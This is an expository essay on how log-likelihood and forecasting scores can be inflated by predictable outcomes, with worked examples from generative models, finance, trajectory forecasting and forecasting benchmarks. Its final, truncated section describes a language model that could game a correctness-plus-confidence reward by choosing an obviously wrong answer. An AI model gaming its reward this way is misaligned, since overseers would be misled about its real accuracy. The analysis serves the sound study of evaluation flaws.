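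Two quantities can each be hard to predict even when one determines the other exactly. Suppose a dataset lists the length of each journey in kilometres and in miles. The length of the next journey is uncertain, but a model that has been given the kilometres can compute the miles exactly. The log score for the pair is the score for the kilometres plus the score for the miles given the kilometres. The second part has no upper limit, because all the journeys lie on a straight line when miles are plotted against kilometres, and the model can concentrate its density ever more tightly around that line.

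Hoogeboom and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting a two-dimensional bell curve, through small repeated adjustments, to data that contained only the points (0, 1) and (1, 0). The curve needs some spread along the line through the two points, but any spread across the line lowers its score. The fitted curve therefore keeps narrowing towards the line, and its density at both points grows without limit. Testing on fresh data would not limit the score, because every new observation would be one of the same two points.

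Many researchers believe that images and similar data have this structure on a larger scale. Under the "manifold hypothesis", real images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence, including estimates that images vary in orders of magnitude fewer independent directions than they have pixels. Treating all the data as exactly on the surface is a simplification. If the data only lie very near it, the best score is finite but may be extremely high.

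### Why the propriety proof gives no ranking

The log score is strictly proper, but it fails when the forecaster knows the exact answer, because she can't report what she believes. Her belief is a point mass, which puts all the probability on one exact value and has no density. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) notes this in its definition of the log score for continuous outcomes. Any density she reports only approximates her belief, and a narrower one would score higher, so there is no best report.

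The identity behind the proof also fails. It splits the expected score into −H(p) − KL(p‖q), where p is the true distribution and q is the forecast. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the differential entropy H(p) is ½ ln(2πs²) + ½, which falls towards minus infinity as s approaches zero. The KL divergence from a point mass to any density is plus infinity, because the density assigns that point zero probability. The identity then becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, stress that the divergence is infinite for every density even though the expected log scores differ. A higher score therefore no longer means a smaller divergence from the truth.

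Scoring a point mass by its probability would not solve the problem. A forecaster who put all her probability on the correct temperature would score ln 1 = 0, while a rival who spread his density evenly over a tenth of a degree containing the outcome would score ln 10 ≈ 2.303. These scores should not be ranked together, because one is the logarithm of a probability and the other of a density per degree. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) accordingly defines a separate log score for discrete distributions, based on probabilities alone.

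A small example from the 2022 paper by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues shows how a wrong forecast can win. The outcome is −1 with probability 30% and +1 with probability 70%. Each forecaster reports a blend of two bell curves centred on −1 and +1, with the same σ for both curves. One forecaster has the right weights, 30% and 70%, and another has badly wrong ones, 80% and 20%. Their expected scores are easy to work out:

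| Weights on −1 and +1 | σ | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% (correct) | 0.1 | 0.773 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.1 | 0.190 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.05 | 0.883 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.001 | 4.795 |

If both forecasters use the same σ, the one with the correct weights scores 0.583 nats higher. This is the KL divergence between the two pairs of weights, as the propriety proof would predict for a yes-or-no question. That advantage is fixed, but halving σ adds 0.693 nats. The forecaster with the wrong weights can therefore overtake his rival by halving his σ, and can extend his lead without limit by shrinking it further.

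Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved a general version for data on a manifold. For almost any distribution on the manifold, however far from the true one, some sequence of densities approaches that distribution while growing without limit at every point of the manifold. They build the sequence by blurring the distribution with a little random noise and steadily reducing the noise. They call the result manifold overfitting, because the model learns where the data can be but not how often they fall in each place.

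The theorem proves only that such densities exist, not that models will learn them. In the example with two outcomes, the correct weights score best at every σ, so a fitting procedure that adjusted the weights carefully as it narrowed the curves would recover them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues nevertheless write that recovering the truth would be "a coincidence", and their experiments give this some support. They fitted a variational autoencoder, the type of neural network that Mattei and Frellsen studied, to the same two outcomes. It gave +1 a probability of only 53%, even after they rounded its outputs to −1 or +1. They also fitted a different type of model to points scattered unevenly around a circle. Its density concentrated on the circle but was highest at the top, although most of the points were on the right. Both are toy problems, and a limited model may go wrong for other reasons.

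A good model can also get an enormous score, so a very high score does not prove that a model is wrong. In a 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that if a sequence of densities converges to the true distribution on such a thin surface, the densities must grow without limit on the surface or arbitrarily close to it. They conclude that researchers should not use test log scores to judge generative models when the data lie on a manifold.

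### Collapse onto training points

Statisticians have long known of a similar fault that comes from memorising the training data. A Gaussian mixture model describes data as a blend of several bell curves, each with its own centre and width. Fitting it by maximum likelihood can centre one curve on a single training point and keep narrowing it, which raises the training score without limit. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces this observation to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956. It also cites a later result by Biernacki and Chrétien that the standard fitting algorithm, expectation–maximisation, converges extremely fast once it is near such a solution.

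A textbook example by Bishop assigns half the probability to an ordinary bell curve and half to a spike on the first training point. That point's score rises without limit as the spike narrows. Each of the other training points loses at most ln 2, or about 0.693, compared with using the bell curve alone, because the curve is half as high. The total training score therefore has no maximum.

The fault shows up on held-out data. If the quantity is truly continuous, a new observation almost never coincides with the first training point, so the spike adds nothing to its score, and every new observation scores 0.693 less than it would under the ordinary curve alone. A model made up entirely of spikes does much worse. With 100 training points and a curve of σ = 0.001 on each, an isolated training point scores 1.384, but a new point 0.01 away from its nearest neighbour scores about −48.6. Theis and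 colleagues describe the same model for images. Its pictures are very convincing because they are training images with imperceptible noise, but it scores very poorly on images outside the training set.

Flexible models are at least as vulnerable as mixtures. Mattei and Frellsen showed that the training score can grow without limit even when the network has only one hidden unit. The distributions in their proof are useless as models of the data, since each is a single symmetrical hump around one training point. Li and colleagues had a related problem with adjustable bins, most of which shrank during training until they covered only a small part of the range. This left the density too low in some regions and too high in others. It happened even with continuous data, and they attribute it partly to how their training method moves the bin edges.

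Memorising a training point doesn't improve the score on new data if that point never recurs. But if a sensor reads exactly 0 on many days in both the training and test periods, a spike at 0 raises the test score as much as the training score. For this reason, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that comparing training and test scores can't detect manifold overfitting. Collecting more data doesn't prevent it either. A model needs more capacity to memorise more training points, but a spike on a repeated value needs no more capacity for a million observations than for ten.

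### How the score depends on units

Restating a temperature forecast in Fahrenheit shifted its log score by only 0.588 nats, but other changes of unit can shift a score much further. Programmers often divide pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, by 256 to put them between 0 and 1. The new unit is 256 times as large as the old one, so every density is 256 times as high and every log score rises by ln 256, or 5.545 nats (8 bits), per pixel value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its total score rises by about 17,035 nats although the forecast has not changed.

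The gap between two models' scores does not change, but the percentage difference does. Suppose two models average −2.0 and −1.5 nats per pixel value on the original scale, so the second model's score is 25% closer to zero. After the division they average 3.545 and 4.045, and the second model's score is 14% higher. If someone rescales the data for only one model and doesn't correct for it, that model gains 5.545 nats per value without predicting any better.

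Changes of scale other than simple multiplication follow the same rule, called the change-of-variables formula. If z is a smooth, reversible function of y, the density of z is the density of y divided by the absolute slope of z with respect to y. For example, if a forecast of a price y is restated as a forecast of its natural logarithm, the log score rises by ln y, which is 5.298 for a price of £200. The correction depends only on the outcome, so it is the same for every model. With several quantities, the determinant of the matrix of slopes replaces the single slope.

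The same forecast of a length scores 13.8 nats higher in kilometres than in millimetres, as much as a bell curve centred on the outcome gains when it becomes a million times narrower. An evaluator therefore can't spot a spike just by looking for scores above zero.

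## How one predictable outcome can decide a comparison

When a forecast covers several quantities, evaluators usually add up the log scores. A spike on one quantity can then outweigh the model's scores on all the others. Suppose each test case has ten variables. Nine are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tenth is always 0, perhaps because a sensor is broken. Two models forecast all ten variables with bell curves centred on 0 and differ only in the widths of those curves.

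Model A assigns the correct width of 1 to the nine uncertain variables and a width of 0.1 to the constant. Model B assigns a width of 3 to the nine, three times the correct width, and 0.0001 to the constant. Their expected scores are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each uncertain variable | −1.419 | −2.073 |
| All nine uncertain variables | −12.770 | −18.658 |
| The constant | 1.384 | 8.291 |
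| Total | −11.387 | −10.367 |

Model B wins by 1.020 nats per case, although it is worse on every variable whose outcome is uncertain. Its 90% intervals for those variables are 9.87 wide instead of 3.29, and they contain virtually every outcome. It loses 0.654 nats per variable as a result, or 5.888 in all. But its curve for the constant is 1,000 times narrower than Model A's, which gains it ln 1,000, or 6.908 nats. Model B would have won with any width below about 0.00028 for that curve.

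More test data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The gap between the two models' scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of about 1.9 nats, so over 100 cases Model B's average lead of 1.020 nats has a standard error of about 0.19 and would be highly significant. Adding more uncertain variables doesn't help unless something limits how narrow a width a model can predict for the constant. With a hundred of them, Model B would fall 65 nats behind, but it could make up the loss with a width just under 4 × 10⁻³⁰ on the constant, and double-precision numbers can be far smaller than that.

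### The 64th pixel

Uria, Murray and Larochelle (2013) ran into this problem with photographs in *RNADE*. Their neural network predicts variables one at a time, each given the ones before it, using a blend of several bell curves. They trained it on 8-by-8-pixel patches of monochrome images, so each patch has 64 numbers.

Zoran and Weiss, whose experiments they were following, had subtracted each patch's average brightness from its pixels. The 64 values then always sum to zero, so the last pixel is minus the sum of the other 63. In a preliminary experiment, the network always predicted a very narrow spike of probability centred on the 64th pixel's true value. Unlike a broken sensor's reading, this pixel varies from patch to patch, so it would look normal on its own. Adding random noise before the subtraction would not have removed the relation, because the noisy values would still sum to zero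 afterwards.

Zoran and Weiss had modelled the patches with a blend of 64-dimensional bell curves, which can become arbitrarily thin along the one direction in which the patches never vary. Uria and colleagues pointed out that such a model could reach arbitrarily high scores. They called the likelihoods that two earlier papers had reported on these data "difficult to interpret".

They fixed this by discarding the bottom-right pixel. This loses no information, since the other 63 pixels determine it, and a given forecast would get the same score whichever pixel they dropped. Zoran and Weiss had meanwhile projected the patches onto 63 directions instead. If those directions are perpendicular and span all the ways the patches can vary, the change-of-variables formula makes every score ln 8, or 2.08 nats, lower than it would be after dropping a pixel. Results from the two methods therefore need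 converting before they can be compared.

Without the 64th pixel, Zoran and Weiss's model averaged 152.8 nats per patch on a million test patches, and the best version of the new network averaged 152.1. If that pixel had been scored, halving the width of a model's spike on it would have added about 0.7 nats, as much as the difference between the two models. Making the spike 120,000 times narrower would have raised the lowest of the twelve test scores in the comparison from 141.1 to about 152.8.

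### Zeros and ties in time series

Prices on an exchange move in fixed steps, and over short intervals they often don't move. *An Intraday GARCH Model for Discrete Price Changes and Irregularly Spaced Observations* (2022) includes two models that treat these price changes as continuous. One uses a normal distribution, and the other uses Student's t distribution, whose extra parameter, ν, controls how slowly its tails fall away. The paper reports two average log scores for each model, one for its density and one for the probability it implies for the discrete price change.

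| Model | Log score of the density | Log score of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | −1.202 | −1.233 |
| Student's t | 106.150 | −3.103 |

Student's t scores 107 nats higher than the bell curve on density but 1.870 nats lower on probability. As a geometric average, it gave the actual price changes less than a sixth of the probability that the bell curve did. Fitting it to maximise the density score drove ν down to a median of 0.010, which produces a distribution with density piled up at zero and extremely heavy tails.

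The heavy tails of Student's t make this possible. A single very narrow bell curve at zero would incur an enormous penalty whenever the price moved. With Student's t, once the width is tiny, halving it again adds 0.693 to the score of every zero and subtracts only 0.693ν from the score of every other value, which is 0.007 when ν is 0.010. If a share z of the values are exactly zero, halving the width raises the total score whenever ν is below z/(1 − z). At ν = 0.010, this holds even if only one value in a hundred is zero. A model with no restriction on ν can therefore raise its score without limit on any series with repeated zeros, including a test series with a similar share of them.

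Repeated values cause the same trouble when the data are times. In a Hawkes process, which researchers use to model orders arriving at an exchange, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The log score is the sum of the log rates at the event times, minus the rate integrated over the whole period. *LOB modeling using Hawkes processes with a state-dependent factor* (2021) considers a period of length T with just two events, both with the same timestamp.

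Suppose a record of length T contains two events with the same timestamp. In the model, the background rate is 1, and each event raises the rate by n, with the rise decaying exponentially at rate 2n. The background subtracts T from the score, and each event's rise subtracts at most ½, however large n is. The rate at the second event is 1 + n, so the total score is at least ln(1 + n) − T − 1, which increases without limit as n grows. Two events never occur at exactly the same time in the model, but they can appear to in real records because clocks have limited precision.

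### Parked cars and people standing still

Traffic data contain many easy outcomes, although the evidence that they distort log scores is less direct. Thuremella, Ince and Kunze (2024), in *Risk-aware Trajectory Prediction by Incorporating Spatio-temporal Traffic Interaction Analysis*, found that 27% of the vehicles in the training data of nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, had a maximum speed of 0. One possible reason is that data preparation set the speed to 0 for any vehicle that moved less than a metre while in view. Vehicles that set off later did not get this smoothing, so a model might recognise from a perfectly smooth past that a vehicle would stay put. Thuremella and colleagues describe this as possible "cheating".

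Four seconds ahead, the baseline model's distance error averaged 0.14 metres for stationary vehicles and 3.54 metres for moving ones. The overall average of 2.21 metres implies that about 39% of the test vehicles were stationary. Predicting all of those perfectly would improve the overall average by only about 5 centimetres, because a distance error can't go below zero. The log score has no such limit. If those vehicles didn't move at all and a model's forecasts were centred exactly on their positions, making the forecasts ten times narrower in both directions would add 4.6 nats for each stationary vehicle and 1.8 nats to the average over all vehicles.

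Much smaller differences decide comparisons in this field. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019), which presents a forecasting model from the self-driving company Waymo, describes a gain of roughly 0.2 nats per coordinate as "quite significant". If 39% of vehicles were perfectly still, a model could gain that much by making its forecasts for them 1.7 times narrower. Chai and colleagues found that most recorded vehicles were parked or driving straight, and they limited each kind of trajectory to 5% of their dataset. They also reported log scores separately for seven kinds of movement. A simpler model that predicted a single path did reasonably well on stationary and slow vehicles but fell far behind on faster ones.

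In *Generative Hybrid Representations for Activity Forecasting with No-Regret Learning*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2019) forecast where a person in a kitchen would be over the next five seconds, assuming that people tend to stay still. One version of their model averaged 288 nats per forecast, while for a variational autoencoder they could establish only a lower bound of 130. Yet when each model drew 12 possible paths, the best of the 12 was about equally close to the truth, with average squared errors of 0.304 and 0.319. The gap of up to 158 nats covers 75 coordinates, so predicted distributions about eight times narrower in each coordinate could account for it. It is unknown how much of the gap came from people standing still. Guan and colleagues recognised that the score might be unbounded on such data, so they set a minimum width and added a little noise to the recorded paths.

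The main public benchmarks for vehicle forecasting now use measures other than log-probability. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) explains that the Argoverse 2 and Waymo benchmarks score a few predicted paths, typically six, by how close the nearest one ends to the vehicle's true position, or by whether any ends within a set window around it. Waymo's main measure also scores stationary vehicles as a separate group. A model therefore can't win either benchmark by placing a spike of probability on a parked car, but developers still commonly train these models on log scores, which creates the same incentive to narrow the forecasts.

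### Near-duplicate variables

Some variables almost determine each other, such as the readings of two thermometers on the same wall. Suppose two variables each have a standard deviation of 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A model given the first can predict the second with a typical error as low as √(1 − ρ²), so the best expected score for the second is −1.419 − ½ ln(1 − ρ²).

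| Correlation | Remaining typical error | Best expected score for the second variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.419 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | −0.589 |
| 0.98 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 1.689 |
| 0.99999 | 0.0045 | 3.991 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

As long as the correlation is below 1, stating too narrow a width still lowers the score, so a model can't get a high score on a near-duplicate by overstating its confidence. But the high score may reflect little more than the ability to copy one column into another. At a correlation of 0.99999, a model gains 5.4 nats by finding the link, more than it would lose by stating widths three times too large on eight other variables.

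In tests on five small datasets, Uria and colleagues followed earlier work by removing one variable from every pair with a correlation above 0.98. They did not report how much this changed the scores. The rule misses many exact relations because it compares only two variables at a time. Subtracting the mean from 64 uncorrelated variables of equal variance gives each pair a correlation of only −0.016, but any 63 of the resulting values determine the last. The rule can also miss curved relations between two variables, since a standard normal variable has zero correlation with its own square.

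### Whether the spike deserves its score

Model B's spike is a correct forecast because the tenth variable is always 0. The forecast is also more precise than Model A's, so a gambler betting on the variable's fourth decimal place would do better with Model B. Uria and colleagues found it "reassuring" that their network had learned the relation among the pixels, since a model that didn't would have missed something true.

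It is hard to decide how much credit such a discovery should earn. Suppose a pixel has 256 possible brightness levels. A forecaster who always knows the level scores 0, and one who gives every level the same probability scores −ln 256, or −5.545. Perfect knowledge therefore earns 5.545 nats more than complete ignorance, a large but finite reward. With densities, the reward keeps growing as the forecaster narrows the spike around the correct value, even once the spike is narrower than the precision of the recorded data.

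If the broken sensor reports whole numbers, Models A and B both gave practically 100% to the reading that occurred, yet Model B scored 6.908 nats higher on it. Model A's developers could regain the lead by changing 0.1 to 0.00001. Model B's developers could then reduce their own value, and both teams could continue until they reached the limits of the computer's number format, without learning anything about the other nine variables.

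So the spike is correct, but the ranking still doesn't show which model forecasts better. The right response depends on where the predictability comes from. Uria and colleagues called the relation among the pixels "spurious" because it came from a step in preparing the data, and they did not want it to dominate their results. An evaluator loses nothing by ignoring that relation. But if the test is meant to show whether a model can discover such a relation, the evaluator has to keep the variable and decide how precise a prediction must be to earn full credit.

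### What ordinary training does unprompted

A contestant who noticed the constant variable could game the score by setting the width of its predicted distribution to 10⁻³⁰⁰ by hand. But ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting produced both the spike on the 64th pixel and the collapse of Student's t on its own.

Training on an uncertain variable settles at a width σ equal to the typical error, where the expected score peaks. If the variable is constant and the model predicts it exactly, the score has no peak, and its slope with respect to ln σ is −1 at every width. Many networks, including the one Uria and colleagues built, compute σ as the exponential of a number that training adjusts. Each training step then lowers that number by the same amount, which divides σ by the same factor. At 0.01 per step, the width falls from 1 to 0.0001 in about 920 steps and keeps falling.

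Training also has to move the centre of the curve to the right value. Each adjustment is proportional to the error divided by σ², so it becomes very large as the curve narrows. Uria and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by σ so that narrow curves would move more slowly, and this sped up training.

A model's width on an easy variable may therefore depend mostly on training time and the minimum width the software allows. Two honest teams could arrive at widths of 0.1 and 0.0001 without either noticing that the variable was constant. The total is equally uninformative whether or not a spike was deliberate, so an evaluator doesn't need to know which it was.

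Training on easy cases may also make a model worse at hard ones. More than a quarter of the training vehicles in a study by Thuremella and colleagues were stationary. When the researchers gave these vehicles no weight in training, the average miss for moving vehicles four seconds ahead fell from 3.54 to 3.35 metres. An approximate log score for all vehicles, calculated from sample trajectories, also improved, though both gains were small.

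### Warning signs

The most direct check is to look at the score for each variable separately. *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (2021), a comparison of models that predict how a system will respond to actions, builds its log score from one-dimensional densities and compares it with a simple baseline's score. It uses the baseline partly because raw log scores depend on units, which it describes as a particular problem for distributions that are partly continuous and partly discrete. It also excludes test points to which a model gave a density below about 1.5 millionths, and reports how common they are. This stops a few bad misses from dominating the average but does not correct scores that are too high.

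In the ten-variable example, separate scores for each variable show that Model B loses on nine and wins on one. Removing any one of the nine uncertain variables increases Model B's lead to 1.674 nats, but removing the constant puts Model A ahead by 5.888 nats. If one variable determines another, the breakdown depends on the order in which the model predicts them. For example, a model that predicts a journey's length in kilometres and then in miles will put the spike on the miles, and reversing the order moves it to the kilometres. When the easy outcomes are particular cases, such as parked cars, a breakdown by variable may not show them, so the evaluator needs separate scores for each kind of case, like those that Chai and colleagues reported.

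A width at the smallest value the software allows is another sign. It means that a narrower curve would have scored even higher, so the score depends on a constant that a programmer chose. An evaluator can test this by making the minimum ten times smaller and fitting the model again. Each variable with a spike at the minimum will gain about 2.303 nats, while the scores for uncertain variables should barely change. Suppose a model is right about all nine uncertain variables and always uses the smallest permitted width for the constant:

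| Smallest permitted width | Total for ten variables | Total without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −11.387 | −12.770 |
| 0.001 | −6.782 | −12.770 |
| 0.00001 | −2.176 | −12.770 |
| 0.0000001 | 2.429 | −12.770 |

Longer training, double-precision arithmetic or storing a calculated column to more decimal places can raise a score in the same way. A narrow width is a problem only when the ranking depends on it. An evaluator can check this by replacing each density with the probability of an interval that matches the precision of the records, and seeing whether the models rank differently, as they did with the price changes.

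Evaluators can find some predictable outcomes before fitting a model. Counting repeated values reveals constant columns, frequent zeros and tied timestamps. The covariance matrix, which records how each pair of variables varies together, reveals any exact linear relation, even one that involves all 64 pixels, because some combination of the variables then has zero variance. It may miss a curved relation, such as the one between a variable and its square.

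## Easy questions when the outcomes are discrete

A probability can't exceed 1, so a model can gain very little on a discrete outcome that it already predicts well. Suppose a test contains 900 easy words, and a model gives each of them 99%. It loses 0.01005 nats per word, or 9.05 nats in total. A second model that gives each word 100% loses nothing, so it scores 9.05 nats higher, which is the most it can gain. If the test instead had 900 constant sensor readings scored by density, a model could gain 2,072 nats by making its curves ten times narrower, and another 2,072 by narrowing them tenfold again.

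The rival also takes a risk to gain its 9.05 nats, because its total score will be minus infinity if even one of the 900 words turns out differently.

Easy words can still decide a close contest. Suppose the test also contains 100 hard words, and the first model gives each of them 20%. The rival can give them as little as 18.3% and still tie, as long as every easy word it was certain of turns out to be correct. Even complete certainty about the easy words can't make up for a lower probability than that on the hard ones. Easy discrete outcomes do more harm through the way people average scores, and when forecasters can control what an evaluator scores.

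### Diluted averages

A model that gives 20% to each of 100 hard words has a perplexity of 5.0 on them. If the test adds 900 easy words, which the model predicts at 99%, its perplexity over all 1,000 words is 1.19. A much better model, which gives the hard words 40%, now looks only slightly better:

| Test text | Perplexity, 20% on hard words | Perplexity, 40% on hard words | Better model's lead in total log score |
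|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard words | 5.00 | 2.50 | 69.3 |
| The same plus 900 easy words | 1.19 | 1.11 | 69.3 |

The easy words don't change the ranking or the total lead, and they don't make a lead less statistically significant. Suppose two models' scores on the hard words differ by 0.1 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 hard words, that lead is one standard error. Adding 900 words on which the models tie divides both the average lead and its standard error by about ten, so the lead is still about one standard error.

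The average can mislead people who read it on its own or compare averages from different texts. A weak model can have a lower perplexity on legal boilerplate than a strong model has on poetry.

### Noise that lowers the loss

Some researchers use a model's log score to judge the text instead of the model. They reason that a language model that has learned what good writing looks like should give it a higher probability than bad writing. The same idea applies to music models, which cut a recording into short tokens and predict each token from those before it.

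Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, tested this idea by replacing part of each music clip with white noise of the same loudness. Each clip was 15 seconds (750 tokens) long, and the noise started five seconds in and lasted from 5 to 200 tokens, or 0.1 to 4 seconds. They used clips from 20 songs in the training data of the MusicGen models, 140 pieces that the smallest of those models had generated, and 78 classical pieces. They measured how the noise changed each clip's loss, meaning its negative log-likelihood, under four MusicGen models.

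Short bursts of noise hardly changed the loss, and longer ones lowered it. Across about 78 combinations of model, dataset and noise length, the correlation between noise length and the change in loss was below −0.85. Li and colleagues found a similar trend with a different model, YuE, on the training songs and the classical pieces. They found no clear trend on music that YuE had generated, but the noisy clips still had lower losses than the clean ones.

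The loss on individual tokens explains the result. It jumps for about the first five tokens of noise, which don't fit the music before them, then drops and stays low because these models predict the noise better than real music. As a made-up example, suppose the loss is 3 nats on each token of music, 5 on each of the first five tokens of noise, and 2 on each later one. Replacing five tokens of music with noise then raises the clip's total loss by 10 nats, replacing 15 leaves it unchanged, and replacing 200 lowers it by 185.

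If each additional token of noise saves about the same amount, the correlation will be strong however small that amount is, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The 78 combinations also reuse the same clips and closely related models, so they are far from independent.

Easy tokens are only part of the problem. In another test, Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the music without adding noise. Short shuffles made the loss spike, but long ones left it close to its original level, even though they ruined the structure of the piece. The models apparently adapt quickly to the most recent music and make little use of what came earlier.

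These results don't count against the log score as a way to compare models, because propriety concerns different forecasts of the same outcomes, and here the same forecaster was scored on different outcomes.

### Choosing the questions

People on forecasting websites usually choose which questions to answer, so they can raise their average log scores by answering only the near-certain ones. Ranking people by that average therefore discourages them from attempting hard questions.

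Metaculus uses two scores that subtract a reference forecast's log score from the forecaster's own. The Baseline score compares her with someone who gives every option the same probability. With N options it is

Baseline score = 100 × [1 + ln q(y)/ln N],

so guessing scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. This corrects for the number of options. A guesser's log score is −0.693 on a yes-or-no question and −2.079 on a question with eight options, but his Baseline score is 0 on both.

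A forecaster's Peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between her log score and that of each other forecaster who answered it, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. This corrects for the question's difficulty, but only as measured by the other forecasters' scores.

Suppose Dana gives 99% to an event that everyone else also gives 99%, and Eli gives 70% to another event that everyone else gives 50%. If Dana's and Eli's probabilities are both right, their expected scores are as follows.

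| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.056 | −0.611 |
| Baseline score | +91.9 | +11.9 |
| Peer score | 0 | +8.2 |

Eli is the only one who knew something the others didn't, but only the Peer score ranks him higher. Both scores are still proper, because a forecaster's report doesn't change the reference score that Metaculus subtracts.

However, a Peer score depends on the other forecasters. If they had given Eli's event 30% instead of 50%, his expected Peer score would have been 33.9 for the same forecast. A forecaster can still gain an advantage by picking questions that attract weaker forecasters. She can also copy the site's Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts, which usually beats most of the individual forecasters. To prevent this, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction during the early part of many tournament questions.

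Metaculus ranks tournament contestants by the sum of their Peer scores, and a skipped question counts as 0. A contestant therefore gains almost nothing by forecasting on easy questions where everyone agrees. She can still protect her total by skipping any question where she expects to do worse than the others.

### Difficulty adjustments for AI forecasters

Benchmarks of AI forecasters have a similar problem, because newer models answer different questions from older ones. Most of these benchmarks use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

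ForecastBench poses about 500 questions every two weeks. Its organisers first ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this stopped working once forecasters were answering different sets of questions. The replacement subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

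adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.10. A forecaster who scores 0.03 on a question of difficulty 0.02 gets an adjusted score of 0.11, while one who scores 0.20 on a question of difficulty 0.25 gets 0.05. The second forecaster ranks higher, although her unadjusted score was much worse.

Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which already have a crowd's probability for each event. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, the main leaderboard uses the Brier score of that probability as the question's difficulty. Dominus also reports the institute's own simulations, in which the adjusted score's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier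 score.

A prominent claim depends on this adjustment. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They answered ForecastBench questions only once, in mid-2024, and the AI systems now answer entirely different ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result.)

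Subtracting the market's score is fair only if the difference between a forecaster's score and the market's is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that it isn't. When the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher, so forecasters who get questions that are hard for the market look better than they should. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' average, which went from 0.0173 better than the market to 0.0179 better. This suggests that the mix of market questions hasn't biased the comparison much, although the human average is based on only 57 of them.

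Easy questions also let forecasters do well by copying the market price. About half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and forecasters on the main leaderboard could see a recent price. Of 527 entries with enough questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price available to them. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

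The leaderboard converts these scores to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) introduced the index because squared probabilities mean little to most readers. A forecaster who always gives 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that copying the market price scores 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it.

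The index is also flawed because it shifts with the average difficulty of the questions. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market stayed the same. It fell because newer questions were harder, which raised the average difficulty that the formula adds back.

Kučinskas and colleagues also had to withdraw their claim that the index is strictly proper. On a single question, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58 if she reports 70%, but 70 if she reports 100%. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score then varies less, so taking its square root matters less.

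A question also gets easier as its deadline approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the benchmark Prophet Arena, notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before it resolves. It therefore compares each forecast with the market's forecast at the same moment and leaves out forecasts from the last three hours.

Evaluators must sort questions by difficulty without looking at the outcomes. Suppose 100 events each have a 90% chance of happening, and about ten don't happen. If an evaluator labels questions "hard" when forecasters scored badly on them, those ten become the hard questions, and a forecaster who correctly gave each event 90% appears badly wrong on all of them. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) avoids this by calculating difficulty from how uncertain the systems' combined forecast was. Within each group, it then subtracts the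 average Brier score on each question. Using the outcomes at this step is harmless because they affect only how much is subtracted, not how the questions are grouped.

None of these adjustments changes the ranking when everyone answers the same questions, because everyone loses the same amount. The mix of questions still determines which skills count. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but improves on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages a better (lower) score of about 0.10.

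The contest is much closer under the log score, which rewards foreseeing rare events more than the Brier score does. If the second forecaster is calibrated and equally confident on every coin flip, the averages are −0.347 and −0.338. Always predicting correctly whether a 5% event will happen, rather than forecasting 5% each time, improves the log score by 0.199 nats per question but the Brier score by only 0.0475.

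### Choosing the answer that gets scored

When a language model answers a question and then gives a probability that its answer is correct, it has chosen the event it is forecasting. It can make that event perfectly predictable by giving an obviously wrong answer.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus the log score of its stated confidence. For any given answer, the model does best to state the true probability p that the answer is right. Its expected reward is then

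p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

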